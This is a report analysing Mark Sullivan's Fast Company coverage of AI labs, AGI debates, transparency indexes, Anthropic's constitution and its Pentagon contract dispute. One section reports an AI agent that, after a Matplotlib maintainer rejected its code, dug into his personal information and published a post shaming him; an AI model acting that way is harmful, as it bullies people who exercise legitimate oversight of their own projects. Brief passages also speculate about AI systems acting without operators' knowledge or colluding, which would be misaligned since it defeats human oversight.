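# Mark Sullivan's Fast Company coverage of AI labs and AI risk

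## Mark Sullivan's career, subjects and newsletter

Mark Sullivan is a technology journalist who joined the US business magazine Fast Company in January 2016. He writes mainly about artificial intelligence, covering the companies that build it, their products and their funding, and, less often, the harm it might do. He also writes the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, AI Decoded. Fast Company's readers are mostly business people, and they often read about the safety of AI systems in stories about contracts or competition between companies.

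A few terms come up throughout his coverage. An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google DeepMind (Gemini). A model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, images or video and then produces its own answers, pictures or computer code, which is why people call the technology generative AI. A benchmark is a standard test that lets buyers and researchers compare models.

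Guardrails are limits on what a model will do. A lab can train the model so that it tends to refuse certain requests, add software around it, such as an age check, or forbid certain uses in a customer's contract. A contract is effective only to the extent that somebody enforces it. A trained refusal applies wherever the model is used, though users can sometimes talk the model out of it.

### From consumer hardware to AI

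Sullivan covered consumer technology before AI. He worked at Light Reading, a telecommunications trade publication, and later spent nearly seven years as a senior editor at PCWorld and its sister site TechHive, writing product reviews, opinion, event coverage and how-to guides. He then covered Apple and health technology for 21 months at VentureBeat, a technology news site. Roush (2016) reported this history and Sullivan's degrees from Creighton University and Northwestern University in *Fast Company hired VentureBeat’s Sullivan*, when the magazine hired him. In his VentureBeat biography, Sullivan also listed CNET and Wired as employers and mentioned appearances on CNN, Fox Business and Al Jazeera US. He stated there, before he began covering AI labs, that he held no financial positions in the companies he wrote about.

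Fast Company hired him as a senior writer to cover major consumer hardware and software companies. He still has that title, but his author biography in the magazine now gives his beat as emerging tech, AI and tech policy. The change was probably less abrupt than it sounds. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the big consumer technology companies put generative AI at the centre of their plans, so a reporter who already covered Apple and Google had to cover it too. Sullivan's articles are only part of the magazine's AI coverage. As Roush reported in *Fast Company hires Heilweil as senior writer* (2025), it hired Rebecca Heilweil that September to write about subjects including AI and technology policy.

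His latest known byline is on the AI Decoded issue of 21 May 2026. Whether he still held the job in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

### AI Decoded

The newsletter was running by October 2023, though its launch date is unclear. An issue from that month, which survives as Fast Company Middle East's *Why everyone seems to disagree on how to define Artificial General Intelligence*, welcomes readers to a "weekly LinkedIn newsletter". By the time of Fast Company's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), the greeting no longer mentioned LinkedIn, and readers signed up for a weekly email. The newsletter had also become closely tied to Sullivan's name. In November 2025, a Fast Company writer recommended five AI newsletters and jokingly added that an editor had wanted readers to know about Sullivan's as well. LeadingAge Ohio's *Five AI Newsletters to Make You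 Sound Smart Quickly* (2025) reproduces part of that text.

The Middle East edition republishes issues as ordinary web articles, under a headline that fits only the first item. The October 2023 issue, for example, looks like an article about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to learn any intellectual task a person can. In the lead item, Sullivan reports from a San Francisco conference where speakers could not agree on a definition of AGI, and he ends with an argument about how the race to build it is affecting safety work. Two shorter items on other subjects follow.

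One is a news report on an index that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence released that day. The index grades the ten biggest model developers on how much they disclose about their models, across 100 aspects of how they built them and how people use them. Sullivan cites the view of Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre for research on such models, that transparency has suffered as commercial competition has grown. Only Meta and Hugging Face scored above 50 percent. Sullivan also points out that Anthropic, which split off from OpenAI with a focus on safety and transparency, scored lower than OpenAI.

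The other item is closer to a column. The investor Marc Andreessen had just published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay against slowing technology down. Sullivan compares it with a description by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, of the "naive optimist", a Silicon Valley type who ignores the possible ill effects of a new technology and presses on. He points out that Andreessen stands to profit from AI, quotes three passages, and credits a reporter at Axios with noticing that the words "unintended consequences" appear nowhere in the essay. He also says he suspects, without citing a source, that many technology leaders agree with Andreessen, even while some of their peers publicly call for regulation. This mixture is typical of the issue, where Sullivan combines reporting and opinion in the same paragraph and uses the first person to mark his opinions.

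The opening slot can hold an interview instead of an argument. In May 2026, during the week of Google's annual developer conference, it featured an interview with Tulsee Doshi, a vice president for product at Google DeepMind. Sullivan introduces the interview with a list of Google's announcements: personal AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), code generators, search tools and a model for generating physically accurate video. Fast Company Middle East ran the same interview.

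### Fifty headlines

QOSHE, a site that indexes columnists, lists fifty of Sullivan's headlines from 12 November 2025 to mid-March 2026, nearly three a week. The count below was made for this report and covers only those four months. It is rough because only the twelve newest entries have summaries. The other 38 were sorted by headline alone, and another reader would sort a few of them differently. Two entries from 4 December 2025, both about Nvidia and health care, look like versions of one story.

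| Kind of story | Headlines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Products and how people use them | 14 | "Anthropic’s new Claude Opus 4.6 aims to think through bigger codebases" |
| Business | 13 | "Is CoreWeave the AI boom’s canary in a coal mine?" |
| Government, law and politics | 11 | "Nvidia’s Washington charm offensive has paid off big" |
| Interviews and one person's statements | 6 | "Altman: Once upon a time, Google could have dominated OpenAI" |
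| Harm or misuse of AI | 5 | "AI face swapping video could be a bonanza for scammers" |
| Other | 1 | "Tracking Jeffrey Epstein’s influence on the cutting edge of tech research" |

Sullivan's headlines name OpenAI and Anthropic most often. Nine name OpenAI, its products or its chief executive, Sam Altman, and nine name Anthropic or Claude. Seven name Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use to train their models. Google and Apple have four each, and Meta has two. A headline that names two companies counts once for each. Two of Apple's four are about its removal of apps that track US immigration agents, which is not an AI story. Four headlines name Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who was then leaving Meta to start his own company.

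The share of these headlines that concerns AI risk depends on how broadly risk is defined. Five, or 10 percent, are mainly about harm from AI, including stories about the scammers and about an AI agent that tried to shame a software engineer who had rejected its code. Including stories about rules and guardrails that might prevent harm adds six more: three on the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI, two on state and federal regulation, and an interview with Amanda Askell, who led the writing of the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. That brings the total to eleven, or 22 percent. This count excludes a story on how the Pentagon dispute lifted Claude to the top of the app stores, because its subject is sales.

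Only one of the 22 headlines from 2025 is among the eleven, compared with ten of the 28 from 2026. The Pentagon dispute, which broke in February, explains part of the rise. The share seems to follow the news, so a count from another season could be quite different. Over the whole period, just over half the headlines are about products or business.

### Google, Apple and Meta

*Gemini 3 may be the moment Google pulls away*, published in Fast Company Middle East on 19 November 2025, shows how Sullivan covers a product launch. He starts with test scores. Google's Gemini 3 ranked first on LMArena, where members of the public choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of reasoning and knowledge, it scored 37.4 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Sullivan reports that it also won on tests involving images and video,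 but adds that users care about a model's "feel" too, and that many had thought GPT-5's personality was a step down from the previous model's.

Sullivan supports the headline's larger claim, that Google might pull away, by pointing to the company's history and assets. The scores alone would show only that Google was ahead that week. Google was using machine learning in search as early as 2001 and bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, including ChatGPT's. It has indexed the web since 1998, and YouTube gives it a vast store of video at a time when models are beginning to learn from video as they do from text. He concludes that these advantages "may help sustain" Gemini's position.

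Google had nearly all of these advantages in 2022, and OpenAI overtook it anyway. Sullivan writes that Google built a chatbot well before OpenAI did but hesitated to release it because of legal and business worries. If so, Google's resources mattered less than its willingness to use them, and the case for Google pulling away depends on it no longer hesitating. Google's lead was soon challenged, and Sullivan's headline on 12 December was that OpenAI was "clapping back" with GPT-5.2.

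Sullivan mentions safety only once in the Gemini story, in a parenthesis, when he takes Google's decision to release a version to everyone at once as a show of confidence in the model's performance "(and safety)". He does not discuss what tests lay behind that confidence. At the end he describes the stakes of AGI in commercial terms, saying that the company that gets there first may dominate the AI market as Google has dominated search. He adds that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into infrastructure increase the pressure to develop new models "harder and faster". In October 2023 he had treated that pressure as a threat to safety, but he does not make that connection here.

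Sullivan also covered Apple, which, by contrast, was slow on AI. On 1 December 2025 Apple announced that John Giannandrea, its head of AI since 2018, would retire the following spring. Two days later Sullivan published "Apple’s AI chief paid the price for the company’s stalled progress". MacDailyNews, an Apple news site, quoted the article at length in *It’s a wonder Apple’s so-called AI strategist John Giannandrea lasted so long* (2025). Sullivan did write that it was a wonder Giannandrea had lasted, but the site added the sneering "so-called", and Sullivan was more careful about assigning blame. He cited reports that Giannandrea wavered over how much of the processing for Apple's voice assistant, Siri, should happen on the phone and how much on a server. He also allowed that other executives may have resisted Giannandrea's plans, or that Apple's leaders may have feared generative AI would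 compromise users' privacy and expose the company to lawsuits.

Sullivan presents this as conjecture. He is more certain that by 2024 Apple's leadership, including its chief executive, Tim Cook, had lost confidence that Giannandrea's group could turn research into "useful (and safe)" products. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) broadly supports this account, describing a "fumbled entry into generative AI" two years behind ChatGPT. Sullivan also found it interesting that Apple's press release led with the departure and only then introduced the successor, Amar Subramanya from Microsoft, given that the company wanted to signal a fresh start.

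Both stories present caution about privacy or the law as a reason for falling behind. That is a fair way to explain a company's market position, though it leaves open whether the worries were sound. By 26 January 2026 Sullivan was at least considering another view of Apple, with the headline "How Apple’s late AI adoption could transform from a weakness to a strength".

The Meta story, from 6 January 2026, is about the benchmarks themselves. LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, had told the Financial Times that the company's researchers "fudged a little bit" when they tested Llama 4, the family of models Meta released in April 2025. Sullivan's explanation, carried on Briefly's aggregator page *Yann LeCun*, is that Meta used different versions of two models, Maverick and Scout, on different benchmarks. Customers assume that a column of scores comes from one model, but if the developer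 picks the best version for each test, there may be no single model that performs as well as the scores suggest. Sullivan notes that many outside testers had already run their own evaluations and could not match Meta's results.

The interview came from another newspaper, and the suspicion was already months old. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the use of different models came out almost immediately after the release. The news in January was that a senior insider had admitted it. The Decoder wrote of manipulated benchmarks, while Sullivan wrote more cautiously that Meta's method "may have made the model look better than it really was". His caution is reasonable, since he was relying on one departing employee's account. The admission also bears on his Gemini 3 story from seven weeks earlier, which repeated a string of launch-week scores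 without saying who had run most of the tests.

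## The dispute over artificial general intelligence and its dangers

AGI has no agreed test because the people trying to build it disagree about what it is. Definitions ranged widely at TED AI, a conference Sullivan covered in his newsletter of 18 October 2023.

### Where to set the bar

Sullivan wrote in that issue, which Fast Company Middle East republished, that some people depart from the usual definition of AGI. They require that the system learn completely new tasks without explicit instructions or examples in its training data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said on stage that people must be able to teach the system anything they can teach a human. Sullivan called this definition fairly conventional, "if vague". OpenAI had also defined AGI as a system that surpasses humans at a majority of economically valuable tasks, a definition Sullivan considered less demanding.

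Sutskever's definition is much stricter than the economic one. A machine fails it if there is even one skill that a person can learn and the machine cannot. Under the economic definition, a company could announce AGI while its system still failed at nearly half of paid work and all unpaid work.

One person at the conference told Sullivan anonymously that AI companies were starting to manipulate the definition of AGI so that they could claim it sooner. Sullivan's explanation was that the first company to reach "some definition" of AGI would get attention and probably a higher valuation. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made a similar complaint on the record in Sullivan's Fast Company explainer *What is AGI in AI, and why are people so worried*, which seems to date from the same period. Ng told him that AGI was still "very far" off unless one changed the definition,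 in which case it could be three years away "or maybe even 30 years ago". Neither Sullivan nor Ng named a company that had changed the definition.

Sullivan's own example in the explainer, OpenAI, is weaker than he suggests. The company's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman later spoke of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which Sullivan calls a seemingly lower bar. The bar is lower in that Altman dropped the requirement of autonomy, but it may be higher in other respects, since a system smarter than people in general should be able to do most of their paid work. The omission matters because Sullivan thinks autonomy is what makes people nervous about AGI. A system might work without its operator's knowledge, or join with other systems to pursue goals they had set for themselves.

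### Money, speed and the accelerationists

Sullivan says the definition matters because it could affect how quickly companies build safety features into their models. He does not explain how, and the effect could go either way. A company that saved its strictest precautions for AGI would adopt them early under a loose definition and could delay them under a strict one. But a company that declared AGI early and saw nothing terrible happen might become less cautious.

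Sullivan's next argument does not depend on how AGI is defined. He warns that bad actors could use powerful AGI to hurt people and that such systems might "grow and learn independent of human beings". He grants that companies are investing in safety, "and certainly talking a lot about it", but he sees a kind of arms race in which the "economic carrot" of bigger, better models is "overwhelming any idea of developing AI in slower, safer, ways". He cites no spending figures and quotes nobody in support, so this is his own judgement.

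The first half of that judgement, about the money, has held up well. DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, and Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had put it at the top of its agenda by January 2024. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) put US investment in AI at $285.88 billion in 2025. The second half, that the money crowds out caution, is harder to establish. The same report counted a record 362 AI incidents in 2025, but far wider use of AI will produce more incidents even if each product is getting safer.

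Some investors thought caution was the real danger. Fortune described a split between people who wanted to develop AGI slowly and carefully and an "accelerationist" camp that included venture capitalists and the rapper MC Hammer. Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which Sullivan discussed in the same newsletter, makes a strong version of the accelerationist argument. Andreessen argues that AI will save lives, so any delay causes deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He opposes the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology that might do serious harm until they have good reason to think it safe. He says that rule would have stopped nearly all progress since the discovery of fire.

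Andreessen has a point that delay does harm, and a regulator who counts only accidents will miss that harm. But in the passages Sullivan quotes, Andreessen counts only the deaths from going too slowly. Deciding whether to slow down requires comparing those with the deaths from going too fast, and estimating how much a given delay would improve safety. Sullivan's criticism is mostly about Andreessen's investments and the subjects missing from the essay. These are reasons to distrust Andreessen, but they don't answer his claim about lost lives.

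### "Probably not"

The explainer's tone is much calmer. Sullivan writes that it is "Probably not" time to become concerned about AGI, because current systems have not reached that level. He adds, "Not yet." He reports that some researchers think AGI is inherently dangerous, because a system with general knowledge and skill will be able to invent its own plans and objectives. Others expect a gradual approach to AGI, with time to build in guardrails at every step.

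Someone can think that today's chatbots are not AGI and need not be feared as if they were, and also think that their makers should spend more on safety. The newsletter does say that companies should be safeguarding "the models they’ve already built".

The reassuring position in the explainer depends on having time to build guardrails, but in the newsletter Sullivan argues that commercial pressure is taking that time away. If he is right about the race, the gradualists' case is weaker, and he never raises this objection with them. The absence of AGI isn't much of a reason to put off worrying about it either. Both pieces repeat a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AGI would arrive in two to three years, which would leave little time to prepare for a system that might make its own plans. Sullivan ends the explainer with a different danger, this time to investors, that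 hype will create a bubble that then bursts. He calls this "perhaps the biggest risk to the current AI boom".

### Stanford's index, two editions later

Percy Liang also blamed competition, in his case for the secrecy that Stanford's first transparency index measured. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave the best company, Meta, 54 points out of 100 and the worst 12. Anthropic scored below OpenAI, but the researchers deliberately graded disclosure and not conduct. A company that disclosed it paid workers less than a living wage would still earn the point. Anthropic's low score therefore reflected its openness and only indirectly its safety.

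The order has since reversed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI. The only things OpenAI disclosed that Anthropic did not were a reward scheme for people who report flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. Among the six companies included in all three editions, OpenAI had fallen from second place to fifth and Meta from first to last, while Anthropic had risen to second. Still, Anthropic was one of the companies for which the researchers had to compile the information themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Its score also fell by 5 points between 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's fell by 14.

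The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from the method, since the researchers changed the questions in 2025, raised the standard for several of them, and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

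Competition's role is less clear than Liang's remark suggested. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes the differences in companies' transparency scores mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. IBM scored 95 and Elon Musk's xAI 14, so the market evidently allows companies some choice. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so scored much better as a group. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Sullivan's account therefore fits the companies in the race fairly well, but the industry as a whole less well.

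### Yann LeCun's objection

In *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?*, published in Fast Company on 18 December 2025, Sullivan returned to the meaning of AGI, this time writing that AI companies had used their "quest" for it to "win investment, fascinate the tech press, and charm policymakers". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about AI's effects on society.

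LeCun objects to the concept of general intelligence itself, which he calls "complete BS". People are good at some physical tasks and very good at dealing with each other, but computers beat them at chess, calculators beat them at arithmetic, and some animals are better than them at other things. He argues that humans seem general to themselves only because they can only think of problems they are able to grasp.

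The usual reply is that a creature can be a generalist without being the best at everything. Sullivan attributes this reply only to "lots of people" in AI and neuroscience, and admits, "I don’t know who’s right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon took this side, writing on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported. The dispute may not matter much for safety, because a machine that outdoes people at persuasion, programming and biology could be dangerous whether or not it counts as general.

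Sullivan takes practical advice from LeCun, that labs should work on specific things AI can do now and bring them to market. LeCun also makes a technical argument that large language models, which learn mostly from text, are useful but unlikely to reach human-level intelligence, and that a machine needs a "world model" learned from video, images and spatial data. Hassabis partly agrees. At Davos in January 2026, both men said that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

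On 12 March 2026, Sullivan reported in Fast Company's *Investors bet $1 billion on AI pioneer Yann LeCun’s vision* (2026) that investors had put $1.03 billion into LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. The December newsletter had mentioned a target of $585 million. Sullivan describes the investment as a bet that LeCun is right. Investors had little to go on besides LeCun and his theory because, as The Next Web (2026) noted, the company had no product or revenue and planned to spend its first year on research. In the next item of the same issue, Sullivan wrote that improvements to generative models appeared to be accelerating, but he did not ask what that meant for LeCun's thesis.

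Sullivan presents LeCun as a critic of the industry's sales pitch, but neither newsletter includes his opinion of the danger. TechSpot reported that LeCun has dismissed the idea that AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity as "complete B.S.", nearly the same words he later used about general intelligence.

### Trust, and an agent with a blog

LeCun appears again in *AI’s most important benchmark in 2026?*, Sullivan's Fast Company column of 2 January 2026. Sullivan's answer is trust, and he distinguishes between trusting that an AI system is benevolent, which matters to people who confide in chatbots, and "competence trust", the belief that its answers are accurate. He writes only about the latter. A user starts with easy tasks, moves on to harder ones while the results are good, and pulls back after a failure.

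Sullivan first cites problems from his own work. One chatbot missed part of a long document, despite its assurances that it had taken in the whole thing. Another gave him a research report based on 20 sources but at first did not show which source supported each statement, and two key points turned out to rest on a single doubtful source. He also cites a KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 83 percent expected AI to be beneficial but only 46 percent trusted its output. Yet two-thirds said they sometimes relied on that output without checking it. Many people therefore act as if they trust AI more than they say they do, which complicates Sullivan's claim that trust will determine how quickly people hand over work.

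Sullivan doubted that agents could yet handle complex, ambiguous tasks as a human expert would. He wrote that 2026 would not be the "year of the agent" and that the tools would need a decade to prove themselves. The decade is not up, but his doubt about their ability looks too strong, at least for software. On OSWorld, a test of whether agents can operate a computer, accuracy had already risen from about 5 percent in 2024 to 66.3 percent in 2025, against 72.35 percent for humans, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Sullivan had conceded that LeCun and other doubters might be wrong. Within two weeks of the column, one of his headlines suggested that Anthropic's Cowork might be the first really useful general-purpose agent.

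Six weeks after the column, Sullivan covered a case involving the kind of trust he had set aside. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting tool, rejected a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project did not accept code from agents. The agent looked into his coding history and personal information, then published a blog post attacking him. *An AI agent just tried to shame a software engineer*, published by Fast Company on 13 February 2026, quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and speculated that he felt threatened by AI. Shambaugh wrote that an AI had tried to "bully its way into your software" and that he knew of no earlier case of such behaviour outside a test.

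The agent's code may have been good, but a user who judged the agent by the accuracy of its work would have had no warning of how it would react when somebody turned it down. In the January column, Sullivan had quoted Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, as saying that current models have no "inner will or drive or desire". An agent with a task, access to the web and somewhere to publish can attack a person's reputation without any of these.

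It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described the agent as "allegedly" the post's author, and reported that it apologised the next day and promised to read project policies in future. Gizmodo advised readers to assume for the time being that stories of uncannily autonomous AI might be exaggerated, partly because AI companies benefit from them. The post is a small but real example of the independence that Sullivan worried about in 2023 only if nobody told the agent to write it. Otherwise, a person used a new tool to harass someone.

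### The forecasts, and the calls to slow down

Amodei's forecast of two to three years ran out around the end of October 2026. Whether he was wrong depends on the definition of AGI, as Sullivan's anonymous source might have predicted. In January, Amodei had published a new essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. According to the extracts in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he thought AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own next generation without human help. In an interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast summed up his view as "just a few years away" from "a country of geniuses in a data center". Those targets are more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, so he had changed the goal as well as the date.

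The other forecast in the newsletter came from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. That date is still ahead, and it will be hard to judge a 50 percent forecast from a single outcome. Neither prediction is good evidence for or against a race, because companies can cut corners in pursuit of AGI even if it is further away than they think.

The calls to slow down in 2026 are better evidence. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to their successors. Asking for government and international action makes sense if any company that slowed down alone would fall behind, which is close to what Sullivan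 described in 2023.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Altman, Hassabis and Musk had backed him. This is harder to reconcile with Sullivan's account. In 2023 he suspected that many technology leaders privately agreed with Andreessen, and he thought the money was keeping the industry from considering a slower pace. Three years later, with far more money at stake, the heads of the leading labs were asking for a slowdown. But making a public statement is easier than delaying a product, and Altman was already calling for regulation in 2023.

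Amodei's November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would slow development by only a matter of months, and it relies on the law to hold every leading lab to the same delay.

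David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic might gain from these rules, just as Andreessen stood to gain from speed, because a rich company can handle testing and paperwork more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would most hurt whichever lab was ahead.

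## Anthropic's constitution, the Pentagon dispute and OpenAI's rival deal

Without such a law, the limits on Claude depend mostly on how Anthropic trains it and on what its customers agree to. In January 2026, Sullivan interviewed Amanda Askell about the document Anthropic trains Claude to follow. In February he wrote about the company's refusal to drop two limits from a contract with the Pentagon.

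### How the constitution gets into the model

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), on 21 January 2026. Its title page marks two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and also credits "several Claude models". On 22 January, Sullivan devoted his whole newsletter to Askell. The headline of his *A Q&A with Amanda Askell*, however, calls her "the lead author". Lawfare, a site about law and national security, likewise introduced her on its podcast as the "primary author".

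Askell explained to Sullivan how the constitution, a document of more than 20,000 words, can affect what a model does. Anthropic has the model write "a lot of synthetic data" for use in training. The model invents situations in which the constitution might be relevant, thinks them through and works out what to do under it. It might invent a customer who wants to hear that a bad investment is safe, and then consider how frank to be. Askell said some of the data is meant only to help the model understand the document.

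Anthropic also trains the model to apply what it has read. According to Briefly's summary of the interview, the company asks the model which possible answers fit the constitution, then uses reinforcement learning to reward those answers so that the model gives similar ones more often. If the model misreads a passage, it may write examples and judge answers according to the same misreading, unless somebody at Anthropic notices.

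Sullivan wrote that Anthropic uses the constitution "to govern the outputs of its models". In their preface, Askell and colleagues write that it plays "a crucial role" in training and "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour. "Shapes" is more accurate than "govern" because nobody consults the constitution each time Claude answers, and the document shows what Anthropic wants but not how often Claude complies.

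### The Pentagon's demand

The limits that angered the Pentagon were in its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic signed the $200 million contract in July 2025, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Sullivan described its terms in *Anthropic’s autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (Fast Company, 26 February 2026). The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or as "the brains for autonomous weapons", which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

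Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted, "after the fact" as Sullivan put it, that the military should be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". He summoned Amodei to the Pentagon on Tuesday 24 February and reportedly gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to comply. Hegseth threatened that, if Amodei refused, he would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply its models with no guardrails. He also threatened to declare Claude a supply chain risk, a label meaning that the government's suppliers should avoid or stop using a company's products.

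Sullivan thought Amodei had a strong case because government officials had agreed to the terms. In an interview after the meeting, Amodei justified the terms by saying that the military relies on human judgement to avoid violating people's constitutional rights, and that if AI makes the decisions, no human will be there to object. "Amodei is right," Sullivan wrote, and he called Anthropic's willingness to stand up for its values "laudable".

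He then argued that the position may not last. For years the defence establishment had talked about keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person reviews or approves a machine's decision before it takes effect. Sullivan says that person is often a government lawyer who applies the rules of engagement. But the Pentagon was talking more and more about weapons that handle more of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Commanders like to say that the side with the shorter kill chain wins. Hypersonic missiles, drone swarms and electronic warfare leave less time to respond, and at some point there may be no time for a person to decide. The US might then have to take people out of the loop to keep up with its adversaries.

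This argument resembles the one he made about AI labs in 2023, that competition moves faster than safety efforts, but the competitors are now armies. It is a good argument about some weapons, because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. It is a poor argument about a planned strike on a building, which a lawyer usually has time to review. It also gives no reason to drop the limit on mass surveillance, because the government isn't under that time pressure when it analyses Americans' data.

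### What Amodei objected to

Amodei published his own statement on the same Thursday. Sullivan cites the earlier interview but not the statement, so he probably finished writing before it came out.

In the statement, Amodei accepts much of what Sullivan predicted. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not reject fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei thought might prove "critical" to national defence. He objected that the most capable current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, a phrase EurAsian Times also quoted. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

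Sullivan's headline is therefore a little unfair to the position Anthropic set out that day, which allowed for the future he described. Faster warfare also doesn't make an AI system more reliable, and it makes mistakes more harmful because nobody has time to catch them.

But only one of the two reasons Amodei gave that week could put Anthropic permanently at odds with the kind of war Sullivan expects. Better models will solve the problem of unreliability, and Anthropic can then agree to what it now refuses. The other problem, that a machine won't object to an unlawful order, gets worse as models become more reliable, because they will carry out the order without fail. That is the reason Amodei gave in the interview, so Sullivan's worry was reasonable given what he had heard.

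Anthropic was probably not out of step with opinion outside the Pentagon, either. Diplomats had spent a decade discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the need for human involvement as one of the few principles they widely share. Others also shared Amodei's doubts about the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported that some experts blamed years of AI industry marketing for persuading the government to use the technology for high-stakes tasks. Anthropic is part of that industry and had sold Claude to the military.

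The Pentagon's complaint was mainly about who makes operational decisions. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as writing that it would not let any company "dictate the terms" of those decisions. The commentary in Fortune was sharper, saying that "No one elected Dario Amodei" and that nobody lets the arms manufacturer Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine. But a supplier that declines to sell a product for some purpose does not control the customer's decisions, and the customer can go elsewhere. The complaint is stronger when there is no other supplier, and according to Sullivan, Anthropic was then the only company supplying AI models for classified work.

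Two days after Amodei's statement, the US began bombing Iran. It struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report cited by EurAsian Times. At that rate, about one target every 86 seconds, humans can review targets carefully only if many people share the work or approve targets well in advance.

### Customers, rivals' employees and judges

Anthropic let the deadline pass. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that on Friday 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and the Pentagon ended its contract with the company. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

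Among consumers, however, downloads of Claude and paid subscriptions surged after Anthropic's refusal, according to the summary of Sullivan's 3 March story in his author archive. *This App Just Shot to #1* (2026), an unsigned article in Fast Company's South African edition, reports that Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's store on 28 February (a Saturday, though the article calls it a Sunday) and in Google's on 3 March. It also reports that free users had grown by 60 percent since the start of the year and that subscriptions to two paid plans had more than doubled.

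The dispute cannot explain all of that growth, because most of it could have come before the last week of February. The article credits a Super Bowl advertisement with helping to start the surge, and Anthropic had just made it easier for people to import their history from ChatGPT. A Morning Consult survey of 2,000 American adults is better evidence of public opinion. More than half said the government had gone too far, and nearly four-fifths said humans should make the final decision to use deadly force in war.

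App downloads would do little to make up for the loss of Anthropic's business customers, some of whom also supply the military. In January, Nolan (2026) had cited an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that Anthropic held 32 percent of the business market for large language models, measured by use, and OpenAI 25 percent. OpenAI disputed the exact numbers. Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the government was retaliating against it for exercising its First Amendment right to free speech. It estimated that it could lose "hundreds of millions of dollars".

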